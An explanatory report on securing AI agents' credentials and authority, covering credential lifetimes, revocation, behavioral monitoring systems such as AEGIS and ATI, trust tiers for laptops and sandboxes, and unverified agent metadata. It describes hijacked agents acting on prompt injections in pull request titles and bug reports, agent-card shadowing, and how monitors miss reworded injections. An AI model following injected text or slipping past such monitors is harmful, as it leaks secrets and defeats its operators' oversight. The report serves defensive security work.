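The table compares a stolen credential with a hijacked agent for credential lifetimes of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 12 hours, all of which occur in AWS's systems. In the first case, a thief copies a bearer credential just after its issuer signs it and makes ten calls per second until it expires. In the second, a hijacked agent makes calls at the same rate and renews its credential normally. The company notices the hijacking after eight hours and blocks further renewals, but its services still accept the last credential until it expires. In the worst case, the agent renewed just before the block.

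| Lifetime | Calls by the thief | Calls by the hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 297,000 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 324,000 |
| 12 hours | 432,000 | 720,000 |

Cutting the credential's lifetime from 12 hours to 15 minutes prevents 98% of the thief's calls. The hijacked agent still makes 288,000 calls in the eight hours before anyone notices, whatever the lifetime, because it gets a new credential whenever the old one expires. For the hijacked agent, a shorter lifetime only reduces what it can do after the company discovers the hijacking.

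Let L be the lifetime, D the time until somebody notices the attack, and R the further time until services refuse the credential. The attacker then has access for

thief with one copy: min(L, D + R)

hijacked agent that can renew: D + min(L, R)

The credential's lifetime limits the total time the thief can use it, but can't reduce the hijacked agent's time below D. Binding the credential to a private key widens this difference because it stops the thief but not the hijacked agent.

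Even 9,000 calls can do a great deal of harm. If each call downloads one repository, a hijacked agent can download all 40 of the engineer's repositories in four seconds. Short lifetimes are most useful against a thief who gets the credential late, for example from yesterday's log.

### Revoking a hijacked agent's access

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. The issuer can easily refuse to renew a credential, but getting services to reject one that an agent already holds is harder. Many tokens carry everything a service needs to verify them, so the service checks the signature without contacting the issuer. This saves time, but a cancelled token still passes the check. The service could check each request with the issuer instead, but that adds a delay, and requests would fail whenever the issuer was unavailable. It could also download a list of cancelled credentials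 every minute, which would bring R down to about a minute.

Giving each instance its own identity also lets operators revoke one without stopping the others. If a hijacked billing agent shared a SPIFFE ID with the instance repairing payroll, blocking that ID would stop the payroll repair too.

Cancelling credentials does not remove entries an attacker planted in an agent's memory, so a company has to inspect or restore the agent's memory and files before giving it access again.

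Most importantly, somebody has to notice the attack. With a 15-minute credential and no revocation, reducing the detection time D from eight hours to one second cuts the hijacked agent's calls from 297,000 to about 9,000. If services also refuse the credential one second after detection, the agent makes only about 20 calls. Checking every action is meant to stop an attack within seconds, or to refuse the first bad call.

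### Authority that lapses when its evidence does

An agent that nobody has attacked may still need less authority if the reasons for trusting it no longer hold. AWS advises customers to evaluate agents repeatedly because model updates can change their behavior, teams rewrite their prompts, and new tools expand what they can do. Most permission systems are not linked to such evaluations, so an agent keeps its permissions after an update until an administrator changes them.

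Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a paper from November, proposes such a link. Every piece of evidence e has to meet two conditions at time t:

e counts only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)

X stands for the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the build team tested the repair agent last week and signed the report, then switched the agent to another model on Tuesday. The report is still valid, because its signature is genuine and it has not expired, but it no longer applies, because it describes the old model.

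Evidence that meets both conditions supports claims such as "this agent makes safe edits in billing." A policy turns these claims into permissions, up to a limit declared by the agent's principal (the person or organization it acts for). When evidence stops counting, the system recalculates the claims that relied on it and may reduce the agent's authority, which new tests can restore. From Tuesday until the team had tested the new model, the repair agent might only be able to suggest changes.

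An agent's authority can also shrink when the agent has not changed. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that its owner tested under assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption breaks those assumptions. The system could then lower the agent's position limits, require a person to approve each trade, or restrict the agent to recommendations.

The design handles revocation with a version number, the epoch, which rises by one whenever the agent's authority changes. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order during epoch 41 and the order waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits it, new evidence lowers the trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that relied on the earlier approval would send the order. In Shajari's design, a gateway in front of the broker compares the order's epoch with the current one and rejects the order, which then needs a new approval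 under epoch 42. R is therefore close to zero for any action that passes through such a gateway.

If the epoch changes just after the gateway compares the numbers, an obsolete order may still go through. Only a service that compares the numbers and carries out the action in one indivisible step fully prevents this, and many outside services do not work that way. Shajari's guarantee therefore depends on how the service commits its changes.

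Shajari tested the system in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, checking whether it refused actions by default, reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected outdated orders. The tests show that the implementation works in a single domain. Shajari does not present them as evidence that the method prevents harmful behavior in general.

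A prompt injection, such as a malicious comment, does not invalidate a test report or change the agent's model or tools. The design therefore reduces a hijacked agent's authority only if another system observes the agent's behavior and supplies that observation as new evidence.

### Checking actions against the job

AEGIS, a system that Li and colleagues built, makes such observations on supercomputing clusters. Their method, which they call behavioral attestation, compares an agent's actions with a profile of its job, whereas ordinary attestation compares software with an approved hash.

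1. A user writes the profile, adapts a template, or has a language model derive it from a description of the task. The profile states which files the agent may read, where it may connect, how much data it may send, which tools it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler.
2. A monitoring program in each machine's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, makes a connection or starts a program. Every second, AEGIS signs a report of these events and sends it to a central verifier.
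3. The verifier compares the report with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads.
4. AEGIS responds according to the severity of the violation. It can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files or pause the job. For the worst violations it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a machine with 256 processor cores against four attacks. One hid instructions in a shared data file, one used a temporary folder shared with another user's job, and one used a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent collected the data and a second, cooperating agent sent it out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds.

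This figure mainly reflects the design of the test. Li and colleagues started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval, so half a second passed before the next report. Detection took 50 milliseconds with 100-millisecond intervals and five seconds with ten-second intervals. With one-second intervals, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The kernel monitor adds more overhead when an agent does nothing but handle files. In tests that only opened and read files repeatedly, it made opening them 24% slower and reading them 28% slower.

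Before AEGIS detected the attacks, the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is very little data, but it is enough to hold an encryption key, which can be 32 bytes long. Detection within half a second limits the loss from a large dataset, but the attacker may already have a complete password or key, so the company has to replace it.

In a separate comparison on recorded attacks, AEGIS detected all four. A filter that looks for sensitive data leaving the network, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two. An analysis of each agent's habits detected none. Li and colleagues also removed parts of AEGIS one at a time. It missed one attack each time they removed the limits on data volume, the list of sensitive files, the search for patterns across agents or the search for known injection phrases. A profile that contained only rules about file paths detected none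 of the attacks.

AEGIS leaves the search for injection phrases off by default, so with its default settings it would have caught three of the four attacks in that comparison. Attackers can also evade the search by rewording their instructions. Li and colleagues criticize other defenses for relying on known patterns, but their own perfect score depends partly on matching known phrases.

They also ran six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total, and AEGIS raised no alerts. Forty-two actions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate actions, it would still raise no alerts in a test of this size about two times in three. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 legitimate actions a day would trigger about ten false alarms daily, some of which might suspend its job.

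Writing the profile is as hard as writing a task scope. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action that falls in a gap in the profile does not count as a violation, and they want people to review profiles in sensitive deployments. A profile that is too narrow would raise alerts about legitimate work. AEGIS also relies on the kernel, as SPIRE's node daemon does, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not already control the machine at the start.

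### Which layer stops which attack

The four views suggest different layers of defense, but few experiments add the layers one at a time. Nguyen and Husain (2026) did so in a simulation, published in November as *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. They modeled eight organizations, each with a team of five agents, and ran attacks between two of the organizations. They used five language models, 14 kinds of attack and six legitimate tasks. Each attack had five variations, which they repeated three times. A panel of other language models judged the outcomes.

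ATI first checks that the caller has a key and has signed the request with it. It then checks the caller's certificate, then compares the caller's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. A final layer examines each tool call while the agent works. The table gives the share of attempts that failed before and after Nguyen and Husain added the relevant check.

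| Attack | Layer that addresses it | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| A stolen or forged certificate | Certificate check | 56% | 100% |
| An expired certificate | Certificate check | 54% | 100% |
| A certificate from an authority that vouches for another organization | Certificate check | 75% | 100% |
| A compromised partner organization | Certificate check, through revocation | 37% | 93% |
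| A different model in place of the approved one | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
| A tampered tool | Attestation | 81% | 100% |
| A changed system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |

Attacks that failed before a check existed often failed because a model refused to cooperate. Such refusals are unreliable, since the same attack could fail with one model and succeed with another. A model also cannot be relied on to notice that another model has replaced it, and without attestation this substitution attack always succeeded.

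ATI contained 84% of all attacks with every layer, compared with 43% with none. The eight kinds of attack in the table account for most of the improvement. If all 14 kinds count equally in the average, ATI contained only about 64% of attacks of the other six kinds, which include prompt injection. The attestation layer cannot help with prompt injection, which Nguyen and Husain treat as a separate problem.

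The layer that examines tool calls comes closest to the view that every action must be checked. It checks each database read and write, with rules for writes to other organizations, repeated transactions and bulk reads. The rules for repeated transactions and bulk reads are stateful, so their result depends on what the agent has already done. A permission usually gives the same result however many requests the agent has made.

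Several of the 100% scores follow almost directly from the design, because a program that compares two hashes will notice when one changes. The simulation did not test the harder problem of whether an attacker could falsify the hash, because the check ran in the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain did not measure containers or host machines, and no signature crossed a network. They argue that a stolen certificate is useless without its key, but did not test this. ATI also checked an agent's setup only when a request entered the federation, so it did not check the setups of agents that the request reached later. Together, the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, but they would take longer in a real system where organizations exchange evidence over a network.

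Revoking the compromised partner raised containment to 93%, but in the simulation the other organization already knew whom to revoke. In practice, the partner's agents would keep their access until somebody discovered the compromise.

### When the check makes a mistake

People who favor narrow authority reply that any check on actions will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a check stops 99% of malicious actions and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The possible damage then depends on the agent's permissions. With AgentCore's old default role, one success could expose every agent in the region. With the token for the billing repair, it could affect only billing and the shared library. The services enforce this limit even if nobody recognizes the attack, and they don't have to judge whether an action suits the task.

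A company can also check permissions before it deploys an agent. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reports that Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, says AWS Greenlight examines AI agents' access controls with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a set of rules allows. This could in principle reveal in advance that a role gives access to other agents' conversations, but it could not show whether an agent will misuse access it needs.

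Some agents remain dangerous even with very narrow permissions. For example, if an attacker hijacks an agent that may only issue refunds of up to $50, it can make ten calls per second and pay out $450,000 in 15 minutes, with every refund within its permissions. Checking every action against a stateful rule that allows 20 refunds an hour would limit the loss to $1,000 in the first hour. A narrower token cannot do this, and the check doesn't have to recognize the attacker's text.

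Neither approach would stop a hijacked repair agent from weakening a security check inside billing, because both the task scope and an AEGIS-style profile would allow those edits. Someone has to review the change itself, and the company has time to do that because the agent ceiling prevents the agent from deploying its own work.

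## Should an agent on a laptop get less authority than one in a hosted sandbox?

In the billing example, the agent runs in a container on a company server. Many engineers would instead start it in a terminal on their own laptop. The model and task would be the same, but the agent could access more, and a verifier could find out less about it.

A program on a laptop normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so an agent can open almost any file that person can. These files often include SSH keys, which log in to servers and code hosts, and saved browser sessions, which let anyone who copies them act as the logged-in user. Malware running under the same account can also read the agent's credentials. NIST says local agents are also hard to keep in a central register.

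The operator of a hosted sandbox chooses its image, network connections and credentials, so it can isolate the agent and tell a verifier what it started. A laptop has no outside operator with this control. Its security chip can prove which laptop is calling, and a company that manages the laptop can require certain settings and signed programs. But reports of what is running come from the laptop's own operating system, and anyone with administrator rights, including malware that has obtained them, can falsify those reports.

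Isolating an agent on a laptop is easier than proving to a remote service that it is isolated. NIST expects local agents to persist and suggests running them in a tightly controlled container or a hardened harness. A container could keep the repair agent away from the engineer's SSH keys. A remote service would benefit less, because it would have only the laptop's own report that the container existed.

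### Who chooses the credentials

AWS distinguishes agents on developer machines from agents in hosting environments, largely by who chooses their credentials. On a developer machine, the developer names an AWS profile in a settings file, and the agent can do whatever that profile allows. AWS warns that developers often pick their own administrator role or a role they share with colleagues. In a hosting environment, the company attaches a role when it creates the runtime.

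If the engineer and the agent use the same role, a limit on the role restricts both of them. AWS's managed MCP servers avoid this by adding a marker that the caller can't forge to every request they pass on. A company can then let the engineer delete files but refuse deletions that carry the marker. If a developer runs the MCP server instead, that server sets its own tags, so the company has to trust that nobody has modified it. Even the managed version has a gap on a laptop, where coding assistants usually have a shell. If an agent runs the delete command in that shell, the request doesn't carry the marker, and AWS treats it as the engineer's.

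A company can also give an agent too much authority. AgentCore's old default role let one hosted agent read other agents' conversations, and a careful engineer could have given a local agent far less access.

### Attacks on laptops and on hosted agents

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes five security incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, two of which show the danger of keeping keys on personal machines. In 2025, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for more secrets. The Shai-Hulud worm stole software publishing tokens that worked from any computer and used them to add itself to packages its victims maintained. A sandbox that installed a malicious package could also have lost its credentials, but it would have held only those for its own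 task.

In another case, "Comment and Control" (2026), an attacker wrote instructions in the title of a pull request, a proposed change to a repository. Several coding agents that ran automatically on hosted build systems followed the instructions and leaked the repositories' secrets. In a fourth case, a malicious bug report led an agent to publish private code. This happened because the agent's token covered every repository the user could reach, and such a token would have been just as dangerous in a sandbox.

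Ganesan picked these incidents to illustrate different failures, so they can't show whether attackers succeed more often on laptops or in hosted sandboxes. They suggest that isolation helps most against malicious software nearby and much less against malicious text in the agent's input.

### The case for trusting the laptop

A local agent often has a person watching it. The engineer can stop the billing repair if the agent starts reading payroll, whereas a hosted agent may work overnight unwatched. Approval is also easier to get locally, because the person who understands the task is already there.

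That person can become a target, though. MCP's elicitation feature lets a request for more input reach the user in the middle of a task, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password. DePriest, Wang and Malnick (2026) argue in *NIST and AI agents*, a post from the password-manager company 1Password, that access should depend on the latest attestation, with as little human intervention as possible, and that any system open to prompt injection should be treated as compromised from the start. Neither human approval nor attestation covers everything, since an engineer may approve a bad request and attestation cannot detect a malicious instruction.

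Privacy also favors the laptop. A hosted agent passes the documents it works on through its memory and search stores. Bodea and colleagues point out that both can expose sensitive data to the cloud's hypervisor or to other customers' programs unless something isolates them. A local agent avoids that exposure only if its model also runs on the laptop, and most local agents send what they read to a remote model.

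An agent's exposure to outsiders depends more on its job than on where it runs. A hosted agent that answers public messages or reviews every pull request constantly processes text from strangers. A local agent usually starts when its user gives it a task, but it can still read text from strangers, such as a comment on a billing test. A company that assigned authority by runtime isolation alone would give a public agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore more authority than an engineer's supervised assistant.

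The person's presence is therefore a reason to allow specific actions that they see, but not to give the laptop a broad credential that malware could use unnoticed.

### An illustrative set of trust tiers

A trust tier is a class of runtimes that receive the same limit on authority because the evidence about them is equally strong. The tiers below are an illustration for the company in the billing example. No standard or vendor prescribes them, and the lifetimes are round numbers, not recommendations.

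| Tier | Evidence | Maximum credential lifetime | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | A credential alone, such as an API key | 5 minutes | Read public material |
| Device | A company-managed laptop, agent software with an approved signature, and a key in the laptop's security chip | 15 minutes | Read what the task needs and propose changes for review |
| Hosted sandbox | The host's attestation that it started an approved image in isolation, with limited network access | 1 hour | Also write to the task's resources |
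| TEE | A fresh quote from a processor on the company's list | 1 hour, or a single use for an irreversible action | Also use sensitive keys, such as one that signs software for customers |

The tier can only remove permissions from the agent ceiling. A repair agent in a TEE still could not deploy anything, because the company never allows repair agents to deploy. The task may also require a shorter lifetime than the tier allows. Lifetimes are shorter in the lower tiers because credential theft is more likely there. Short lifetimes do little to restrain a hijacked agent, so the last column matters more.

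### The billing repair on a managed laptop

The engineer's request gives the agent three permissions: read billing, read shared and write billing. On a managed laptop, the device tier keeps both read permissions but replaces write billing with permission to propose a change, which the repository service holds until a reviewer accepts it. This adds little work if the team already reviews code, and the reviewer might notice a weakened security check.

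The lower tier works only if the agent can't get around it. If the engineer's own SSH key is in a folder the agent can read, a hijacked agent can use that key instead of its token to write to all 40 repositories. To prevent this, the company would have to run the agent in a container or a separate account, or move the engineer's keys into hardware too. Engineers may also resent the restriction and lend the agent their login. NIST says the secure path in consumer products has to be the easy one, and the same is probably true for engineers working to a deadline.

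A proposed change can do harm before anyone accepts it. In "Comment and Control", a pull request's title was enough to hijack hosted agents that held secrets. A hijacked laptop agent could attack a company's automated pull request reviewer in the same way, so that reviewer should have no access to secrets. The human reviewer should also approve the change from a device other than the engineer's laptop, because malware on the laptop could accept it through the engineer's logged-in browser.

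### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposes a way for a local agent to use strong credentials without holding them. The proposal is modeled on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key pair for each website. The private key usually stays in secure hardware, and the browser determines which site is asking, so a fake site can't trick the user into signing in to the real one. Agents can't use passkeys directly because each use requires a gesture from a person.

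The Agent Authenticator is a background program that holds keys in the device's secure hardware and signs requests for the agent. It runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. Ganesan treats the model and everything it starts as untrusted.

1. The repository service sends a random number. The authenticator creates a key pair for this agent and this service only, and produces attestation that covers the number.
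2. The authenticator shows the engineer a draft mandate in plain language, on the laptop or on a phone. A mandate states which services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval, whether it may delegate, the minimum level of evidence, and when it all expires.
3. The engineer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. Passkeys sign a challenge, and the challenge here is a hash of the mandate, so existing passkeys work without changes.
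4. The service checks the attestation and the signatures, then stores the agent's public key as a separate credential linked to the engineer's account. It can later revoke this credential without affecting the engineer's login.
5. When the agent asks to read billing, the harness takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection. The model has no say in it. The authenticator compares the request with the mandate and signs a statement containing the address, the action, a new challenge from the service and a counter that always rises.
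6. The service verifies the statement and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. If the counter has not risen, somebody may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it.

Suppose the mandate lists writing to billing as an action that needs approval. Before signing, the authenticator sends a description of that write to the engineer's phone. The engineer's passkey then signs a hash of the exact statement, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action. This would let a company restore the third pair on a laptop, one write at a time. The engineer would still have to read the change itself, because a description such as "write to billing" could apply to either a good fix or a back door.

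If the malicious comment directs the agent to payroll, the authenticator refuses because the mandate does not include payroll. If the comment directs the agent to an attacker's server, there is no key for that address. Malware under the engineer's account can't copy the key but can request a signature, so the authenticator accepts requests only from processes it launched. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process sent a request, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

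The same protocol works in the cloud, where the authenticator releases keys only if the environment's measurement matches, and each credential lasts for one task. An agent that moves from the laptop to the cloud gets a new key and a mandate no wider than the old one. To let services compare such different environments, the authenticator reduces their evidence to four levels:

- AL0: keys in software
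- AL1: keys in the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity
- AL2: keys in dedicated hardware, such as a laptop's TPM, with no isolation of the software around them
- AL3: keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measured runtime

A service can then write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without understanding every manufacturer's format.

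The authenticator also records each request it signs or refuses, and links the records so that later changes can be detected. Each signed request includes the hash of the latest record, so every service that receives one has a partial copy of the evidence. Edits to local files need no credential, so they don't pass through the authenticator. The harness can report these edits, and the log labels them as reported by the harness.

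Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. Nobody has built the full system yet, so these are untested judgments. Ganesan counts the Nx attack as blocked because there would be no credentials on the disk to steal, but that is true only if the engineer's other tools also stop keeping them there. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, so many services would need to change first. For services that don't change, the authenticator can obtain old-style tokens and keep them from the model, but it rates the resulting actions no higher than AL1.

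### Borrowing assurance levels from people

Ganesan's levels resemble a system that NIST already has for people. NextgenID's *IAL3 and the Identity Assurance Problem in Agentic AI* explains that NIST grades two things separately. The identity assurance level (IAL) measures how sure an organization is of who someone is, and the authenticator assurance level (AAL) measures how sure it is that the person logging in is the same person. A bank that checked a customer's passport carefully and then accepted a password for every login would combine a high IAL with a low AAL.

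In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to Booth and colleagues, the digital identity software company SpruceID recommends that NIST borrow heavily from the AAL guidelines to develop equivalent levels for agents. It proposes tying each agent's long-lived identity to particular hardware, software and an organization, and issuing permissions separately for each task or session. It opposes requiring a person to log in again for each interaction. Instead, an agent that needs more access would send a request to a human approver, or to another agent that a person has authorized to decide. The request must be clear to someone who reviews it later without having followed the task.

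Other proposals borrow different parts of NIST's system.

| Proposal | What it grades | How the levels work | Where it requires secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpruceID | Authentication | Asks NIST to develop levels that map to the AAL | Does not specify by level |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Proof of the agent's identity | An agent's own claims are enough at IAL-1; IAL-2 and above need credentials from a trusted party | Recommends it for high-risk, high-capability agents |
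| Lombardo and colleagues | Identity and authentication, on two scales | Five identity levels, from none to a verified environment | Nowhere |
| Ganesan | Protection of keys and the runtime | AL0 to AL3 | AL2 and AL3 |

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, Amazon, IBM and Intel, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in 2026. An internet draft by Lombardo, Levy and Saxe (2025), which lapsed in January 2026, describes two scales. At level 1 of the first, a program has only a credential such as an API key, and the service can't distinguish two programs that share it. At level 2, the environment attests to each program, which is roughly what SPIRE does. Level 3 adds checks on the software, its configuration and its supply chain, and level 4 adds verification of the environment itself. The second scale was meant to grade authentication,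 but the draft only lists eight aspects of it, such as where a credential may be stored and how its owner recovers it, without turning them into levels.

The analogy with people is limited because an agent can keep its assurance level while following a stranger's instructions, whereas a person who logs in at AAL3 still has their own judgment. SpruceID accepts that prompt injections will sometimes succeed and relies on narrow permissions and monitoring to contain them. The levels also start from a person who delegates authority, and an attacker might impersonate that person. Pindrop asks for assurance levels that account for deepfakes in its comment to NIST.

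*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews over 80 comments that NIST received in a separate inquiry on agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters who discussed identity broadly agreed that the existing guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. NIST has not settled the matter, and its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on a rolling basis.

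### Would tiers shut out self-hosted and open software?

A developer who compiles an open-source agent at home has no approved signature for it. A small company that runs containers on its own server may have no attestation that outsiders recognize. Both would fall in the lowest of the illustrative tiers when they called another company's service, however careful they were. ACT, the App Association (2026), which represents small and medium-sized developers, also responded to the NIST inquiry. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, it was the only respondent to warn directly that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock small developers out.

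Even well-founded technical requirements can exclude people. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers because containers share the host's kernel. The security argument is sound, but a rule requiring virtual machines would favor companies that already use them over those that would have to switch.

The usual reply is to define tiers by evidence, not by who owns the server. A company can supply some of that evidence itself. It can run SPIRE, which is open source, on its own machines and sign its own builds of open-source software, and most recent laptops have a security chip. Lombardo and colleagues deliberately require no special hardware at any level, because many common environments can't provide it. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a public registry that ties agents to hardware but admits software-only agents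 at a lower tier, where they can build up a reputation.

This reply works well inside a company, which can decide whose evidence to accept, but less well between companies. A bank that receives a request from an unknown agent will probably recognize attestations from a few large cloud providers before it studies a small company's server. The highest tier also depends on keys that chipmakers and cloud providers control. Drake's lower tier lets small developers take part, but at a disadvantage.

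Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that this is a serious problem yet, because the companies advising NIST work on many different parts of agent systems and none dominates. They worry more that whichever identity design NIST adopts will become the one everyone else has to build for. Making the standard voluntary may not help much, because courts could treat it as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers could require it.

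### What a single scale hides

The proposed scales don't even agree on whether a laptop ranks above or below a hosted sandbox.

| Scale | Managed laptop with a key in its security chip | Hosted sandbox with a workload identity but no security hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative tiers | Lower | Higher |
| Ganesan's levels | AL2 | AL1 |
| Drake's registry | Hardware tier | Software-only tier |

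Agents rank higher on the illustrative tiers if they are better isolated. Ganesan's middle levels depend on how well the key is protected, and the laptop's chip protects it better. Drake mainly wants to prevent one operator from creating thousands of false identities, and creating them is expensive if each requires a physical device. A laptop full of malware could therefore rank high on Ganesan's and Drake's scales, while a sandbox with a key that anyone could copy might rank high on the illustrative tiers.

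The Coalition for Secure AI classifies agents on two scales, capability and potential harm. An agent that only reads sensitive data needs attestation of its environment and access limited to the task. A more capable agent that handles low-impact work needs short-lived tokens and monitoring for unusual behavior. In the coalition's main example, an agent that processes invoices can propose payments for a person to approve and make small ones itself. A sample rule allows payments up to 5,000 to approved suppliers if a risk score is low enough. The agent's authority therefore varies with the payment even though its runtime stays the same.

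DePriest and colleagues similarly ask NIST to treat writing software and deploying it separately, because the threats differ so much. In the billing repair, the agent writes code and someone reviews it, so the choice between laptop and sandbox matters less than it would for a release.

Separate conditions are harder to manage than one scale, because four yes-or-no properties, such as isolation, a hardware key, a person's approval and freedom from outside input, produce 16 combinations instead of four tiers. But each rule needs to mention only the properties that matter for its action. The company could allow a write to billing from an isolated sandbox, or from a laptop if the engineer approved that write on another device. For a software release, it could require both the isolated sandbox and the approval.

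## How far can an agent's statements about itself be trusted?

A company that lets isolated sandboxes write to billing, but holds changes from laptops for review, needs to know where each request comes from. The simplest method is for the harness to add a field such as `runtime: sandbox` or `risk: low`, which the token service uses to set the trust tier, but this lets anyone who can write the field choose the tier. A hijacked agent with a shell on an engineer's laptop could send `runtime: sandbox` and receive the write access meant for sandboxes.

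Such fields are self-reported metadata from the agent or its own software. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what someone declares it to be and what others observe it to do. Self-reported metadata provides only the declaration, so the service that receives it needs another source for the observations.

### What a signature adds

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. A harness running on a laptop without a sandbox could sign `runtime: sandbox` with its own key, and the signature would be valid.

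Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which agents find each other and hand over tasks. Each agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a document that lists its name, provider, skills, network address and login requirements. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that other agents use the card to decide whether and how to delegate to that agent. Under the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, providers may sign their cards, and clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

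To verify a card, the client removes the signature, puts the remaining text into a standard form, and checks the signature against the provider's public key. It can take that key from its own list of known providers or fetch it from an address that accompanies the signature. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, writes that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish identity, and describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address. The attacker could sign the copy with a new key and supply that key's address. A client that fetched the key from there would find the signature valid and send its tasks to the attacker. A client that relied on its own list would reject the card.

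An agent's card can be wrong even when it comes from the right company. A2A describes skills with names, tags and examples but doesn't define what they mean, so a provider can list a skill that its agent performs badly. Clients often give the card's text to a model that chooses between agents, and that text can contain a prompt injection. *a2a samples*, a collection of example code for the protocol, therefore tells developers to treat an outside agent's card, messages and results as untrusted input.

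The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes many risks to unsigned metadata and manually maintained lists of approved keys. It recommends trust anchors, which are authorities that services accept in advance and that vouch for other parties' keys and metadata. If a service can't verify a key or metadata through a trust anchor, it should refuse the request rather than fall back on an old key. Trust anchors would stop the shadowing attack but would not show whether a sandbox is isolated, because an authority that vouches for a company's key has usually never inspected the company's sandboxes.

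### Sorting claims by who wrote them first

Software often copies and signs values it has not checked, so the last signature on a claim can be misleading. The table therefore sorts claims by who or what first made them.

| Origin | Examples | Who could falsify the claim | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "This request is low risk" | Anyone whose text reaches the model | The services' own records of what the agent did |
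| Harness | Environment variables, user-agent strings | Anyone who controls the agent's account, including a hijacked model with a shell | A measurement of the harness by the platform or hardware |
| Deployer | OAuth client names, Kubernetes labels, agent cards, tool annotations | The deployer, or anyone with the deployer's access | A review of the code, or a comparison with observed behavior |
| Platform | The namespace and image hash of a container | The platform's operator, or an intruder in its kernel | A hardware measurement |
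| Hardware | A quote from a processor | Someone who extracts the signing key | The maker's certificates and a list of guarded machines |

A model's statements about its runtime can be false even without an attack. The model's only information about the runtime comes from its input, which includes its standing instructions and the output of commands it has run. If an administrator moves the agent out of a sandbox and forgets to update the instructions, the model's statements will still describe a sandbox.

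Harnesses and other client programs usually identify themselves. The user-agent string in a web request names the program that sent it, but a program can send any string. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar field, `clientInfo`, which clients should attach to every request, and servers should attach `serverInfo` to every result. The protocol's July revision removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on what a client sent earlier (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). According to the MCP specification, both fields are self-reported and unverified, and are meant for display, logging and debugging. Developers should not use them for security decisions, or even to change how a client or server behaves.

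MCP servers act on the list of features a client says it supports. One of these features is elicitation, which a server might use to ask the user to confirm a deletion. The answer comes back through the client, so a hijacked client could declare support for elicitation and then answer "yes" without asking the user.

Deployers choose many of the names that administrators and users see. Some login services let a program register itself as an OAuth client and choose the name shown on the screen where users approve access, so an attacker's program could register as "Billing Repair Agent". The identifier that the login service assigns is more reliable because it is unique to that registration, but it does not show who controls the program.

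Kubernetes labels are pairs such as `runtime=sandbox` that deployers attach to pods to sort and select them. Anyone with permission to create or edit pods in a namespace can normally set these labels. SPIRE's node daemon accepts labels as selectors, so a claim can easily be mistaken for evidence. The daemon confirms that the pod has the label and issues an SVID on that basis, but nobody has checked whether the pod is isolated.

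### MCP tool annotations

Tool annotations are statements that an MCP server makes about its own tools. Clients use them mainly to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Four annotations describe risk, and each has a cautious default.

| Annotation | Meaning | Assumed if missing | What a false value could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | The client skips its confirmation prompt before a change |
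| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy data | True | The client gives no warning before a deletion |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | The client retries a payment and pays twice |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | The client treats a stranger's text as internal |

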